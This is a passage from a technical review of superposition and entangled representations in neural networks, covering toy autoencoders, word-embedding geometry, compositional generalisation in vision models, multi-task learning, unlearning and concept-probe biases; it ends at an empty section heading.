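### Phase diagrams over frequency and importance

A phase diagram shows which state a system is in under different conditions, such as whether water is ice, liquid or steam at each temperature and pressure. Elhage and colleagues drew one for two features in one dimension. They fixed the first feature's importance at 1 and varied the second's importance, I, from 0.1 to 10 and the probability that each feature is active, p, from 1 down to 0.01. At each setting they trained ten networks, discarded the one with the highest loss and averaged the rest.

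A few candidate codes are simple enough to compare by hand. With active values spread evenly between 0 and 1, and biases fixed at zero, their average losses are:

| Code | Weights | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Drop the second feature | (1, 0) | Ip/3 |
| Drop the first feature | (0, 1) | p/3 |
| Opposite directions | (1, −1) | (1 + I)p²/6 |
| Same direction | (0.71, 0.71) | (1 + I)(p/6 − p²/8) |

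With opposite directions, errors occur only when both features are active. Each output is then wrong by the smaller of the two values, and the squared error averages 1/6. This code beats dropping the less important feature when p is below 2 min(1, I)/(1 + I). That limit is 1 for equally important features and 0.18 if one feature is ten times as important as the other. The limit for equally important on-off features is stricter, at one half, because two on-off features cancel completely when both are active.

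In both the calculated and the trained diagrams, the best encoding changed abruptly. Near a boundary, a small change in frequency or importance could determine whether the network dropped a feature or stored it in a shared dimension.

The last row of the table comes from Tom McGrath of DeepMind, who solved the bias-free case exactly in a comment published with the paper. For equally important features, storing both in the same direction works better than storing them in opposite directions once p exceeds 4/7. Each output is then the average of the two features, so the network cannot distinguish them even though they are independent in the data. McGrath called this the "confused feature" regime. Features that are too common for the available width can merge in this way, whereas a ReLU can still separate rare features that share a dimension.

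With more features, it helps to measure what share of a dimension each one has:

Cᵢ = ‖wᵢ‖⁴ / Σⱼ (wᵢ · wⱼ)²

The sum includes feature i itself. A feature perpendicular to all others has a share of 1. Each feature in an opposite pair has 1/2, and each in a regular pentagon has 2/5. When Elhage and colleagues trained networks with 400 equally frequent and important features in 30 dimensions, the shares clustered around fractions like these. They suspect these neat shapes are at least partly specific to the toy model.

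In another experiment, five features in two dimensions, each active on 5% of inputs, formed a regular pentagon. Making one feature more frequent moved the other four directions away from it, and making it rarer moved them closer. Below some frequency, the network stopped representing that feature, and the other four formed two pairs of opposite directions.

Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022) proved in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* that the shares Cᵢ cannot add up to more than the number of dimensions. In a full layer, one feature's share can therefore grow only if others shrink. Making a concept more common in the training data may give it a cleaner direction, but this cannot work for every concept at once unless the layer becomes wider or the network drops some features.

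### The kurtosis threshold

Scherlis and colleagues also worked out when sharing dimensions lowers the loss in a network that computes something rather than reproducing its input. The target is a weighted sum of squares, y = Σᵢ vᵢxᵢ². The features xᵢ are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, and vᵢ is the importance of feature i. The network has fewer neurons than features. Each neuron squares a weighted sum of the features, and the output is the total over all neurons plus a constant. With the best constant, the average loss is

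(k − 1) Σᵢ (‖wᵢ‖² − vᵢ)² + 2 Σᵢ≠ⱼ (wᵢ · wⱼ)²

k is the kurtosis, the average of xᵢ⁴ when the variance is 1. It is 3 for a Gaussian and higher for a feature that is usually zero but occasionally large. The first term penalises giving a feature's square the wrong weight. The second penalises overlap, which adds products such as x₁x₂ that the target does not contain. A higher kurtosis increases the first penalty, so the penalty for overlap becomes relatively smaller.

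The threshold appears when the loss is written in terms of the shares Cᵢ. If every direction has its best length, a small increase in Cᵢ lowers the loss at the rate

2 [(k − 1)vᵢ / ((k − 3)Cᵢ + 2)]²

When k is above 3, this rate falls as Cᵢ grows. Each further fraction of a dimension reduces the loss by less than the one before, so dividing a dimension among features of similar importance lowers the loss. When k is below 3, the rate rises with Cᵢ, and the best solution gives whole dimensions to the most important features and drops the rest. When k is exactly 3, the rate is constant.

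Features that are active less often have higher kurtosis. If a feature is active with probability p and its active values are spread evenly around zero, then its kurtosis k is 9/(5p), which exceeds 3 when p is below 0.6. With p = 0.1, k is 18. Suppose a network has three neurons for six such features, five of which have importance 1. The sixth shares dimensions if its importance is between about 0.18 and 2.1. The network drops it if its importance is below that range and gives it its own dimension if its importance is above. At k = 3 both limits are 1, so the feature goes directly from being dropped to having its own dimension as its importance passes 1.

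The threshold of 3 is specific to this model. Shi and colleagues caution that it depends on the features' distribution and on the loss, and that it describes the best solution, which training may not reach. The general pattern depends less on the model. Scherlis and colleagues tested both their own model and the tied autoencoder with three activation functions. In their model, moderately sparse features switched abruptly between having no dimension and having a whole one, while very sparse features shared dimensions. Unlike their model, the tied autoencoder gave a feature almost exactly half a dimension under a wide range of conditions.

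### Correlated and anticorrelated features

Correlation can change how often two features are active together without changing how often each is active. If two equally important on-off features are each active with probability p, and both are active with probability q, storing them in opposite directions gives an average squared error of 2q, while dropping one gives an error of p. Storing both is therefore better when q is less than p/2, meaning each feature is absent from more than half of the inputs that contain the other.

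Two features that never occur together can share a dimension without error by pointing in opposite directions. If they always occur together, opposite directions are worse than dropping one feature, because the two cancel every time. Giving them the same direction reduces the loss to zero, because a single value describes both, but the network has then merged the two concepts completely. More examples in which both features occur together would not separate them.

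Elhage and colleagues tested less extreme cases. In their correlated sets, the features were either all active or all inactive, and each active feature had its own random value. In their anticorrelated sets, only one feature could be active at a time. Networks with enough room stored correlated features in perpendicular directions. With less room, correlated features pointed in similar directions, which made their interference positive, while anticorrelated features tended to take opposite directions. In a larger network with two correlated sets, the directions within each set were nearly perpendicular even though the network as a whole was in superposition.

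The most constrained case had six features in three correlated pairs. When the features were rare, they formed a hexagon with the members of each pair side by side. As the features became more common, the members of each pair, a and b, gradually merged into a single direction for (a + b)/√2, and the network lost their difference, (a − b)/√2. For very common features, the solution matched principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions along which the data vary most.

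### Interference that helps reconstruction

These artificial correlations are much simpler than those in text, where thousands of words occur together to different degrees. Prieto and colleagues took their correlations from WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They kept the 10,000 most frequent words, excluding common function words, and divided the text into lines or paragraphs called records. Each example covers 20 consecutive records and marks each word as 1 if it occurs there and 0 if it doesn't. There were about 1.6 million training examples and 180,000 validation examples.

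Such a list is called a bag of words because it ignores word order. These lists have realistic word frequencies and correlations, and they keep an advantage of the toy models because each word is a feature with a known direction. Prieto and colleagues trained the tied ReLU autoencoder on these lists and studied two ways it can handle interference.

If features are rare and nearly independent, interference between them is noise. The network must filter it out with the ReLU and a negative bias, and it needs ‖wᵢ‖² near 1 to preserve the signal. If features are correlated, the other active features carry information about feature i, so their interference can help.

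A linear autoencoder shows the helpful case exactly. At its optimum, WᵀW is a projection P, which keeps the m directions of greatest variation in the data and removes the others. Measure every feature as a deviation from its average. If all the variation lies within the m directions that P keeps, the reconstruction is perfect and has two parts:

signal = Pᵢᵢ fᵢ, interference = (1 − Pᵢᵢ) fᵢ

The interference is now proportional to the correct value. Removing it would make the reconstruction worse.

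The two solutions differ in the squared norm of W. This norm, ‖W‖², is the sum of W's squared entries, which equals the sum of the squared lengths ‖wᵢ‖². Filtering needs a squared length near 1 for each of the d features, so ‖W‖² is near d. Projection needs only ‖W‖² = m, because the diagonal entries of a projection onto m dimensions add up to m.

Take twelve features that are correlated in a circle, like the months, and store them in two dimensions. The best projection places their directions 30 degrees apart, with

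Pᵢⱼ = (1/6) cos(30° × (i − j))

Each direction has a squared length of 1/6, so ‖W‖² = 2. If the features follow a yearly wave, fⱼ = cos(30° × j), month 0 has the value 1. Its own signal contributes 1/6 to its output, and the two neighbouring months contribute 0.125 each. The month on the opposite side of the year contributes another 1/6, because its value and its overlap with month 0 are both negative. The eleven other months contribute 5/6 in total, which brings the output to 1.

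Filtering would need a total squared norm of about 12 even if the directions overlapped only slightly. In two dimensions they overlap heavily, with a dot product of cos 30°, or about 0.87, between neighbouring directions of length one. To reproduce a single active month exactly while keeping its neighbours' outputs at zero, each direction must have a squared length of 1/(1 − cos 30°), or about 7.5, which totals about 90 across the 12 months. Filtering through a narrow bottleneck therefore requires large weights, and weight decay favours the projection, which needs smaller ones.

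Projection works well only when the context follows the usual correlations. If a single month is active and the biases are zero, for example, the output is only 0.17 for that month and 0.14 for each neighbour. Real text follows these correlations only approximately, so a network can use projection for the shared pattern and a ReLU with a negative bias to suppress some of the remaining errors.

### Months in a circle

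In the Wikipedia data, January occurs with February and December more often than with August. Prieto and colleagues applied PCA to the entries for the twelve months and found that they formed a circle in calendar order. The month directions in a trained ReLU autoencoder with 1,000 dimensions formed the same circle. A linear decoder recovered the months with an R² of 0.98, although no two of their directions were perpendicular.

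The circular arrangement of the months follows from a symmetry in the text. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) observe that how often two months occur together depends only on the interval between them. They prove that this kind of symmetry shapes word embeddings. In a 12 × 12 table of month co-occurrences with perfect symmetry, each row is the row above shifted by one month, and the table's principal components are waves around the year. If neighbouring months occur together most often, the strongest wave completes one cycle per year. It has a sine and a cosine component, which together place the months on a circle.

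*Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) tests this on 17 million words of Wikipedia. The two strongest components, with strengths of 2.17 and 1.59, formed the circle. The next two, at 0.88 and 0.76, formed a wave with two cycles per year. The strengths within each pair differ, but would be equal under perfect symmetry, so the symmetry of real text is only approximate. Only 3,129 of the 19,115 occurrences of "may" looked like references to the month, so the word needed special treatment.

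Removing the most obvious correlations may not remove the pattern. Karkada and colleagues deleted every sentence in which two months occur together, and the geometry persisted at moderate embedding dimensions. They prove that this robustness arises when an underlying variable controls the co-occurrences. For months, this variable is plausibly the time of year, which also affects how often words such as "Christmas" and "summer" appear. Separating related concepts by filtering joint mentions out of the training data might therefore require removing many indirect links too.

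Circles can also form without co-occurrence. Prieto and colleagues trained a network to add pairs of whole numbers modulo 113, where the count returns to 0 after 112. Each pair appeared only once, so the inputs were uncorrelated, yet the number embeddings contained a circle. The network used sine and cosine values to do the addition.

Another network learned to predict which of eight compass directions leads from one US city to another, and a linear probe recovered the coordinates of held-out cities from its embeddings with an R² of 0.98. Keeping only the coordinate directions in the embeddings lowered accuracy from 98% to 93%, while removing them lowered it to 22%. The task can therefore create geometric structure even when no correlations in the inputs would explain it.

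### The Beatles test

To separate helpful interference from noise, Prieto and colleagues compared how well the autoencoder reconstructs a word on its own and in real passages. If a word is reconstructed better in a passage, some of the interference must be helpful. "Beatles" and the surnames of the band's members had an R² near zero on their own but above 0.5 in the validation passages. Context improved the reconstruction of "Beatles" in 81% of the passages containing it. For "mbar", a unit of pressure that appears alongside words such as "barometric", context helped in every passage.

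The ReLU was still necessary because related words raised the output for "Beatles" even when "Beatles" was absent. The negative bias and the ReLU together suppressed this false positive. The negative bias also lowers the output for a word that appears in an unusual setting. When "Christmas" appeared on its own, for instance, its output was only 0.2, against a target of 1.

In a network with 800 dimensions, a linear decoder recovered the 522 most frequent words with an R² of at least 0.5. Another 4,073 words reached this level only with a nonlinear decoder. The other 5,405 words presumably did not reach it with either. Helpful interference is therefore real, but most of the recovered words in this test still depended on nonlinear filtering.

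Even words with an R² below 0.3 clustered by meaning. The network had placed them near related words without storing enough information to recover each one. A cluster of related features on a map is therefore poor evidence that the network can distinguish them.

### Width and weight decay on the same data

With the data held fixed, changing the width of the bottleneck still changed the geometry. Prieto and colleagues compared the months with the first ten Roman numerals, and both groups formed ordered shapes in narrow networks. As the bottleneck widened, the directions for the months became nearly perpendicular first, while the numerals kept their order. The months are more frequent, which helps explain why they separated sooner.

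Weight decay had the opposite effect to increasing width. It restored the clusters of related words at 800 dimensions and kept them visible over a wider range of widths, which fits the norm argument. Prieto and colleagues judged this from two-dimensional maps of the word directions rather than a measure of overlap, so the experiment shows the direction of the effect but not its size. It also does not establish how weight decay affects superposition in language models.

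They also varied the data while keeping the same type of network. When each example covered more text, more words were active at once, so the features were less sparse. But fewer principal components accounted for 95% of the variation, and a linear probe could reproduce more of the ReLU network's output. Longer passages thus strengthened the shared patterns that make interference useful. The clusters appeared again on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, where the days of the week formed a circle.

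### Is overlap between related features a fault?

If overlap between related features improves reconstruction, removing it could also remove useful information. Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025) make this case for language models in *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*. They used a survey in which 1,750 people in the United States rated words on scales such as kind–cruel and soft–hard. They compared the ratings of 301 words on 28 scales with the word embeddings of Gemma 3, a family of language models from Google. They computed a direction for each scale by averaging the differences between the embeddings of opposite words across ten pairs.

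The words' positions along these directions correlated with the human ratings at 0.3 to 0.7. In the 12-billion-parameter model, the cosine between the directions for two scales had a correlation of 0.76 with how closely people's ratings on those scales agreed. For example, when people call a word soft, they also tend to call it kind.

Kozlowski and colleagues then compared these results with those from whitened embeddings, which have no correlations between dimensions. Whitening lowered the average match with the human ratings by about 20%. They conclude that the overlap reflects meaning and is not just noise. They also cite Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart's 1986 argument that overlapping representations of related concepts let a network generalise automatically from one to another.

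The test measured agreement with human ratings, not text prediction, so the 20% drop does not show that the model would perform worse with less overlap. Some of the alignment may also come from the chosen pairs of opposites, because Kozlowski and colleagues estimated each direction separately. Even so, the close match with the survey makes random packing an unlikely explanation for the pattern.

Even when overlap is useful, it makes a single feature harder to change on its own. Kozlowski and colleagues shifted a word's embedding along one scale by 35% of the embedding's length, then asked the model to choose between opposites on the other scales. Moving "winter" towards "beautiful", for instance, also made the model more likely to call winter kind. Across pairs of scales, the unintended effect grew roughly in proportion to the cosine between the two directions. In the one-billion-parameter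 model, it averaged 10 percentage points for the most closely aligned pairs. The effects were smaller in the 12- and 27-billion-parameter models, but the relationship was still clear.

Whether this spillover is a fault depends on the purpose. An association between beauty and kindness helps a model predict what people write, but it causes problems when an edit should change only one of them. Overlap between unrelated features is harder to justify as meaningful, although it lets a network store more of them. It also causes problems beyond interpretability. In the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues, vulnerability to adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes chosen to cause errors, more than tripled as superposition formed. A single score for total overlap cannot distinguish these cases, so an intervention that lowers the score might remove harmful interference, useful associations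 or both.

### What toy autoencoders leave untested

The tied autoencoder uses the same directions to store features and to read them out, which can exaggerate the error caused by overlap. Shi and colleagues calculate this effect for linear decoders, assuming uncorrelated features with equal variance and evenly spread directions of length one. With d features in m dimensions, the tied decoder's error is d/m times that of the best separate decoder, or six times as large for twelve features in two dimensions. Language models can learn separate weights for writing and reading a feature, so a geometry that causes large errors in the toy model may cause smaller ones in a language model.

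An autoencoder's objective also differs from a language model's. The autoencoder must reproduce every feature, with importances that the researcher sets, whereas a language model has to represent a feature only if it helps to predict text. Prieto and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on WikiText-103 to report which words had appeared so far in a passage. The clusters and the circle of months appeared again, but the task was still a form of reconstruction, so the experiment does not test whether they also appear when a network is trained to predict text.

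Elhage and colleagues found networks with two hidden dimensions hard to optimise, so for some of their clearest results they trained each network several times and kept the solution with the lowest loss. Their diagrams are therefore better evidence of which solutions have low loss than of what a single training run will find. They say it is "very unclear" what generalises to real networks, and are more confident in the existence of superposition than in its detailed geometry.

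None of these experiments changes how often a concept occurs in a language model's training text while holding the architecture and optimiser fixed, and then measures interference at equal loss. Karkada and colleagues came closest by deleting sentences that mention two months of the year, but they tested whether a known shape would survive, not whether the network could tell the months apart more reliably.

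## Which concepts appear together, and in how many combinations

Researchers can test the effect of training data more directly in image networks, because they can draw the pictures themselves and choose which concepts appear together. Ten colours and ten shapes, for example, give 100 combinations, such as a red star. Suppose the training pictures include only ten of these, with each colour paired with a different shape, so that every red object is a star and every star is red. A network that must name both the colour and the shape can get both right by recognising either one, or a blend of the two. More examples of the same combinations would not help the network separate colour from shape, just as they would not help with autoencoder features that always occur together.

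The strongest argument that training data is the main way to reduce entanglement is that, if two concepts never vary separately in training, nothing in the loss favours a network that separates them. Mueller, Lee and colleagues point out in *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) that no method can separate two perfectly correlated concepts without further assumptions, although in theory a few examples in which they differ can be enough. Experiments have to determine how many combinations a network needs in practice.

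### More pictures or more combinations

Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, built such grids from five image collections. In each collection they chose two concepts, such as the colour and identity of a digit, with n values each. They trained on k combinations per value, which makes nk training cells, and tested on the other n(n − k). Position, rotation and similar properties varied freely within each cell. The networks were ResNet-50s, a standard convolutional design, with a separate linear output layer for each concept. To make the test easy, they kept the version from each training run that scored highest on the held-out combinations.

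With three values per concept (n = 3) and two combinations per value (k = 2), accuracy was close to 100% on the training combinations, but digit recognition accuracy fell by about 78% on held-out combinations. In every dataset, at least one concept lost little accuracy, with drops from 3% for the orientation of a shape to 17% for the hue of an object. Held-out accuracy improved when Uselis and colleagues raised k and kept n fixed. It also improved when they raised n and left out one combination per value, even though the total number of images stayed the same.

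Adding more images of the same combinations helped much less. Uselis and colleagues enlarged the training sets from 7,500 to 30,000 images, and to as many as 120,000 in two collections, but accuracy still dropped by 60–80% on held-out combinations. This test used three values and one combination per value, the diagonal of the grid. Each colour therefore identified its shape, and extra images added no information for telling colour and shape apart. The result confirms that more images cannot replace missing combinations, but the test did not measure how much they help when the data cover more of the grid than its diagonal.

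Picking the hardest examples does not replace new combinations either. In one small test of active learning, a ResNet-18 trained in rounds, each time on the images it classified with the least confidence. On two standard image datasets, its classes formed less distinct clusters than after ordinary training. The rounds eventually used every image, so the method changed the order of the examples but not the combinations. Class clustering is also only a rough guide to superposition.

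### Why concepts become recognisable before they become separable

To see what had changed inside the networks, Uselis and colleagues ran 100 images of every combination through them, including the held-out ones, and took three measurements. The first was the accuracy of a linear probe trained on all combinations. The second was linearity, which is how well the activations for a picture match the sum of one vector for its colour and one for its shape:

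R² = 1 − Σₓ ‖f(x) − (u + v)‖² / Σₓ ‖f(x) − f̄‖²

Here f(x) is the activation vector for picture x, u and v are the vectors for its colour and shape, and f̄ is the average activation vector. An R² of 1 means every combination is exactly the sum of its parts. The third measurement was the average cosine between colour vectors and shape vectors, which is 0 if they are perpendicular.

| Share of combinations in training | Probe accuracy | Geometry | Accuracy on held-out combinations |
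|---|---|---|---|
| Below 10% | Below 80% | Colour and shape entangled | Chance |
| About 25% to 75% | 100% | Linearity and orthogonality begin to appear | 60–80% |
| Above 75% | 100% | R² above 0.8, average cosine below 0.2 | Above 90% in most collections |

On the ten-by-ten grid of colours and shapes, a probe could recognise every colour once the training data included about a quarter of the combinations. For the representations to be strongly linear, each colour would have to appear with at least eight shapes.

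The gap arises because a probe needs only some boundary with all the red objects on one side, even if the step from blue to red differs between shapes. Suppose a network with two neurons represents a blue circle as (0, 0), a red circle as (2, 0), a blue square as (0, 2) and a red square as (0.8, 2). A probe trained on all four can put its boundary where the first neuron equals 0.4 and classify them all correctly. A classifier trained without the red square would put the boundary at 1, halfway between the red circle and the blue shapes, and would label the red square blue. If the step from blue to red were the same for squares as for circles, the red square would be at (2, 2) and the classifier would label it correctly.

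In this example the best sums of colour and shape vectors still give an R² of 0.95, so a high average does not guarantee the right answer in every cell. Some of the rise in linearity with coverage may also come from testing the network mostly on combinations it was trained on. When training covers 90% of the combinations, 90% of the cells used to compute R² are training cells. The accuracy figures do not have this problem, because they come only from held-out cells.

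Uselis and colleagues also tried a vision transformer in place of the ResNet, and it did not generalise better. Both are general-purpose designs, so this result gives little evidence about architectures built to keep concepts apart.

### What additive structure makes possible

Once the activations are additive, a few combinations determine the rest. For example, the vector for a red square equals the vector for a red circle, minus that for a blue circle, plus that for a blue square. On the ten-by-ten grid, each colour could occur with only two shapes, the one on the diagonal and the next one along, with the last colour wrapping round to the first shape. These 20 combinations link all the colours through shared shapes, so adding and subtracting their vectors gives the vectors for the remaining 80.

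Uselis and colleagues prove that two combinations per value are enough for a linear classifier to generalise perfectly, provided that the activations are exactly additive and the concept vectors span 2n − 1 dimensions, or 19 for this grid. They assume this additive structure, but the networks in their experiments developed it only after training on most of the grid. The proof therefore shows how few combinations are needed to train a new classifier on a well-organised network, but not that training the network itself on 20 cells would organise it.

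Large pretrained networks have some of this structure. Uselis and colleagues tested models such as CLIP, which learns to match pictures with captions, and DINOv2, which learns from unlabelled pictures. They estimated concept vectors from two combinations per value. The best model exceeded 90% accuracy on at least one concept in every collection. CLIP did best on colours and DINOv2 on shapes, but no model was accurate on every concept.

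In a later paper, *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026) asked what geometry a network must have for classifiers trained on some combinations of concepts to work on all of them. They considered yes-or-no concepts and linear classifiers trained by gradient descent on the network's activations. They required the classifiers to be right on every combination and to give the same probabilities whichever permitted training set was used. Under these conditions, each activation vector must be a sum of one part per concept, and the directions for different concepts must be perpendicular.

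The theorem covers two kinds of training set. One contains any selection of just over half the combinations, which is 513 of 1,024 for ten concepts. The other contains a starting combination and one variation for each concept, or 11 combinations for ten concepts. The paper describes the strict requirement for identical probabilities as an idealisation. Real models met the conditions only partly, but those with more of the predicted structure did better on unseen combinations. Overlap between related concepts can help a narrow autoencoder reconstruct its input, as the Wikipedia experiments showed, but according to this theorem it also makes a classifier for one concept less reliable when the others change.

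Uselis and colleagues found that most pairings of a noun and an adjective never occur in LAION-400M, a collection of captioned web images. In *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models*, Qu and Xie (2025) tested whether models are less accurate on word pairs that rarely occur together in the training data. For each pair they calculated the pointwise mutual information, which is the logarithm of the ratio between how often the words occur together and how often they would by chance. This measure adjusts for how common each word is on its own. In models that add a language model to CLIP, its correlation with accuracy was 0.70 on one set of questions about pictures and 0.62 on another. Qu and Xie did not alter the training data, so other properties of unusual pairings could explain part of the correlation.

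### Many tasks on the same inputs

Even a full grid is not enough, because the labels also affect which representation a network learns. Johnston and Fusi (2023), in *Abstract representations emerge naturally in neural networks trained to perform multiple tasks*, generated inputs by converting five independent variables into a tangled code with close to 200 dimensions. They then trained networks to answer several yes-or-no questions about each input, each about whether the five variables lay on a particular side of a randomly placed flat boundary.

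Johnston and Fusi checked whether the variables had become separate by fitting a linear decoder to one half of the range of inputs and testing it on the other half. With one question, the activations collapsed onto a line, which was enough to answer it. With eight questions, the decoder classified more than 90% of the new inputs correctly. With nine, it recovered the value of a variable with an R² above 0.8, although training had never supplied these values.

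The networks separate the variables because of the answers they must produce. Even a hundred questions of this kind depend on only five variables, so the correct answers vary together in roughly five dimensions. Gradient descent strengthens the part of the activations that has this shared structure. Johnston and Fusi confirmed this with questions that lack this structure, which they made by dividing the space of variables into cells and assigning yes or no to each cell at random. The inputs still contained every combination of values, but the networks no longer separated the variables. Networks trained on 15 of the original questions kept most of the separation even when more than 45 random ones were added.

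The number of questions the networks needed to reach both thresholds rose to 14 when each question applied to only part of the range, and also when each training example came with the answer to only one question.

Vafidis, Bhargava and Rangel (2024), in *Disentangling Representations through Multi-task Learning*, proved a related result for networks that receive a series of noisy observations. It has four main conditions:

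- There are at least as many tasks as underlying variables.
- The boundaries between the answers are flat, and together they cover every direction in the space of variables.
- The observations are noisy.
- The network gives the correct probability for each answer.

Noise matters because it turns a yes-or-no answer into information about distance. If the noise in each observation has standard deviation σ and the network has received t observations, a probability p corresponds to a distance from the boundary of

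distance = (σ/√t) Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With σ = 0.2 and t = 4, a probability of 0.84 means a distance of 0.1, and 0.98 means about 0.2. Without noise both answers would simply be "yes". The distances from enough boundaries fix the position of the point, so a network that gives the right probabilities must contain an estimate of every variable. If the output function is S-shaped, as in most classifiers, a linear decoder can read the estimate. Vafidis and colleagues prove that the directions also become perpendicular when random tasks greatly outnumber the variables.

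In experiments with two variables, a decoder fitted to the activations of recurrent networks in three quadrants of the range had a median R² of 0.96 in the fourth, compared with 0.97 for a decoder fitted to all four. Noisier training data improved this kind of generalisation so much that networks trained on three tasks could match those trained on twelve. Transformers represented the variables in nearly perpendicular directions as soon as there were as many tasks as variables, whereas recurrent networks needed many more tasks.

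Training on many tasks had separated the directions, but individual neurons in both architectures were still polysemantic, responding to both variables. Vafidis and colleagues suggest that training on varied tasks may also explain why language models encode concepts that people recognise, but their experiments used a few continuous variables and no text.

### Facts that share a paragraph

The closest experiment on language models concerns forgetting. In *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs*, Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri (2026) further trained language models on facts about invented people, varying only how the text presented them. They then tried to remove some facts and keep the rest, using two methods. One trained the model to raise its loss on the unwanted facts. The other overfitted a copy of the model to those facts and subtracted the resulting change in the weights.

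Wu and colleagues varied the strength of each method and scored the trade-off between forgetting and retention. A score of 0.5 means that wanted and unwanted facts disappear at similar rates. When each fact had its own text, scores were generally around 0.6 or higher. When several facts shared a paragraph, scores fell to about 0.5, with one exception, so it was almost impossible to remove one fact without losing the others in its paragraph.

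Removing every fact in a paragraph worked better than removing one fact from each of many paragraphs. Removing single facts also became much easier when each had its own sentence within the shared paragraph, so the difficulty came partly from the intertwined wording and not only from the facts appearing in the same passage. The number of paraphrases does not explain the difference, because each fact or paragraph had three versions in both conditions.

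The experiment shows that the arrangement of the training text affects how independently a model's facts can change. Wu and colleagues did not measure directions or circuits, so the result does not identify where the facts are entangled. They note that they tested only further training of existing models, because training one from scratch on controlled text was too expensive.

### Entangled concepts in image generators

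Removing a concept causes similar damage in diffusion models, which generate a picture from a written prompt by removing noise in steps. In *You Can't Have It Both Ways* (2026), Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues measured how much of a concept's region in activation space lies close to the regions of related concepts. In Stable Diffusion v1.4, the overlap was 0.27 for "castle" and 0.89 for "dog".

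They prove that, under two assumptions about how activations affect the output, greater overlap forces greater damage to related concepts:

γ ≥ κ(1 − ε)/L

Here κ is the overlap, ε is the highest remaining probability of producing the unwanted concept, γ is the average change in the activations for other concepts, and L is the limit on how quickly the output can change with the activations. If κ is above zero, the unwanted concept therefore cannot be removed completely without side effects.

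All thirteen removal methods showed a trade-off between suppressing the unwanted concept and preserving related ones. None suppressed more than 90% of direct requests for the unwanted concept while keeping a score above 80 for related concepts, on a scale where the original model scores 100. STEREO, one of the most thorough methods, scored 32 for concepts related to "castle" but only 1.8 for those related to "dog".

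Co-occurrence in the training data plausibly contributes to this overlap. The original model often drew a horse when the prompt mentioned a jockey and a racetrack but no horse. Wang and colleagues did not test this cause, because they did not vary the training data. Some of the overlap also comes from the concepts themselves. The neighbours of "dog" include "puppy" and "labrador", and every labrador is a dog, whatever the training data contains. The overlap values also depend on the generation step at which they are measured. For "castle", the overlap was 0.77 at the tenth of 50 steps and 0.27 halfway through. The ranking of the concepts was more stable, and most of the argument depends on that ranking.

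### When the measuring data create the overlap

The directions that Erogullari and colleagues found for "beard" and "necktie" were similar partly because the two labels were correlated. A small calculation shows how large this effect can be even when the network represents the two concepts separately.

The basic concept activation vector is equivalent to the average activation on pictures with the concept minus the average on pictures without it. Suppose a network has one neuron for beards and another for neckties, each with the value 1 when the item is present and 0 otherwise. Half of the labelled faces have a beard and half have a necktie. Neckties appear on 75% of the bearded faces and 25% of the others. The beard neuron's average is therefore 1 higher on bearded faces than on the others, and the necktie neuron's average is 0.5 higher, so the fitted beard direction is (1, 0.5). The same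 calculation gives (0.5, 1) for the necktie direction. The cosine between these fitted directions is 0.8, although the network's own directions are perpendicular. If neckties were equally common on faces with and without beards, the cosine would be 0.

Orthogonalisation fits all the directions together, with a penalty for overlap:

total loss = fitting loss + α‖CCᵀ − I‖²

Each row of C is one concept direction, scaled to length one, and I is the identity matrix. The second term sums the squared cosines between different directions, counting each pair twice, so the beard and necktie pair contributes 2 × 0.8² = 1.28. The constant α sets the strength of the penalty. If α is too small, the directions stay aligned, and if it is very large, they become perpendicular but may no longer point towards their concepts. Erogullari and colleagues could also penalise chosen pairs more strongly.

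The corrected directions are useful for changing one concept at a time, but they are not evidence that the network had separated the concepts, because the penalty would push the directions apart even if it had not. In a second test, Erogullari and colleagues used drawings of birds in which 70% of those with a given beak had a particular tail. They trained the networks and fitted the directions on the same kind of correlated pictures, so this test does not distinguish the two causes either.

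A cleaner test keeps the network fixed and changes only the images used to examine it. *ICON decomposition* did this with a skin-cancer classifier whose training images contained no microscope lenses. The researchers added lenses to the examination images and raised the correlation between lens and melanoma from 0.30 to 0.94. The importance that linear probes assigned to the lens rose with the correlation, reaching as much as 12% of the total across all concepts. The network could not have learned to rely on the lens, so the increase came entirely from the examination images. The ICON method, which estimates how much each concept explains after accounting for the others, kept the lens's share below 1% in the last two layers.

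### Sparse autoencoders on correlated concepts

Sparse autoencoders need no labels, but they can introduce correlations of their own. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) demonstrates this with a sparse autoencoder trained on five known features. The autoencoder could use an average of 1.8 directions per input, slightly fewer than the two features that were active. When one feature was correlated with the other four, the directions learned for those four also contained part of it. That part grew with the correlation, changed sign when the correlation did, and disappeared when the correlation was zero. In *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025), the training method likewise recovered the true features only when their co-occurrence stayed below a threshold.

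Mueller and colleagues generated 382,459 sentences with known voice, tense, sentiment and subject area, and passed them through two language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, whose weights they kept fixed. They repeated some sentences to vary the correlation between two properties, such as positive sentiment and science, up to 1. They then trained several kinds of sparse autoencoder and linear probe on the models' activations.

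Probes and one type of autoencoder identified the concepts about equally well up to a correlation of 0.5, but less well above that. Another type of autoencoder, which learns from the differences between pairs of sentences, stayed stable up to a correlation of 1. Whether correlation in the measuring data harms the results, and by how much, therefore depends partly on the method.

Separating the concepts in this sense did not make them independently controllable. Mueller and colleagues set the best-matching feature for each concept to five times its highest normal value, then divided the effect on the intended concept by the sum of the effects on the others. For a standard autoencoder on Pythia-70M, this ratio averaged 0.29 when the correlation was 0.1 and 0.31 when it was 0.9. With other autoencoders, the ratio sometimes rose and sometimes fell as the correlation increased.

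Correlation in the autoencoder's training data therefore cannot be the main cause of these side effects. They might come from the network itself, but they might also arise because such a large change takes the activations far outside their normal range, or because the feature that best detects a concept is not the one that controls it.

### Which findings survive the objection

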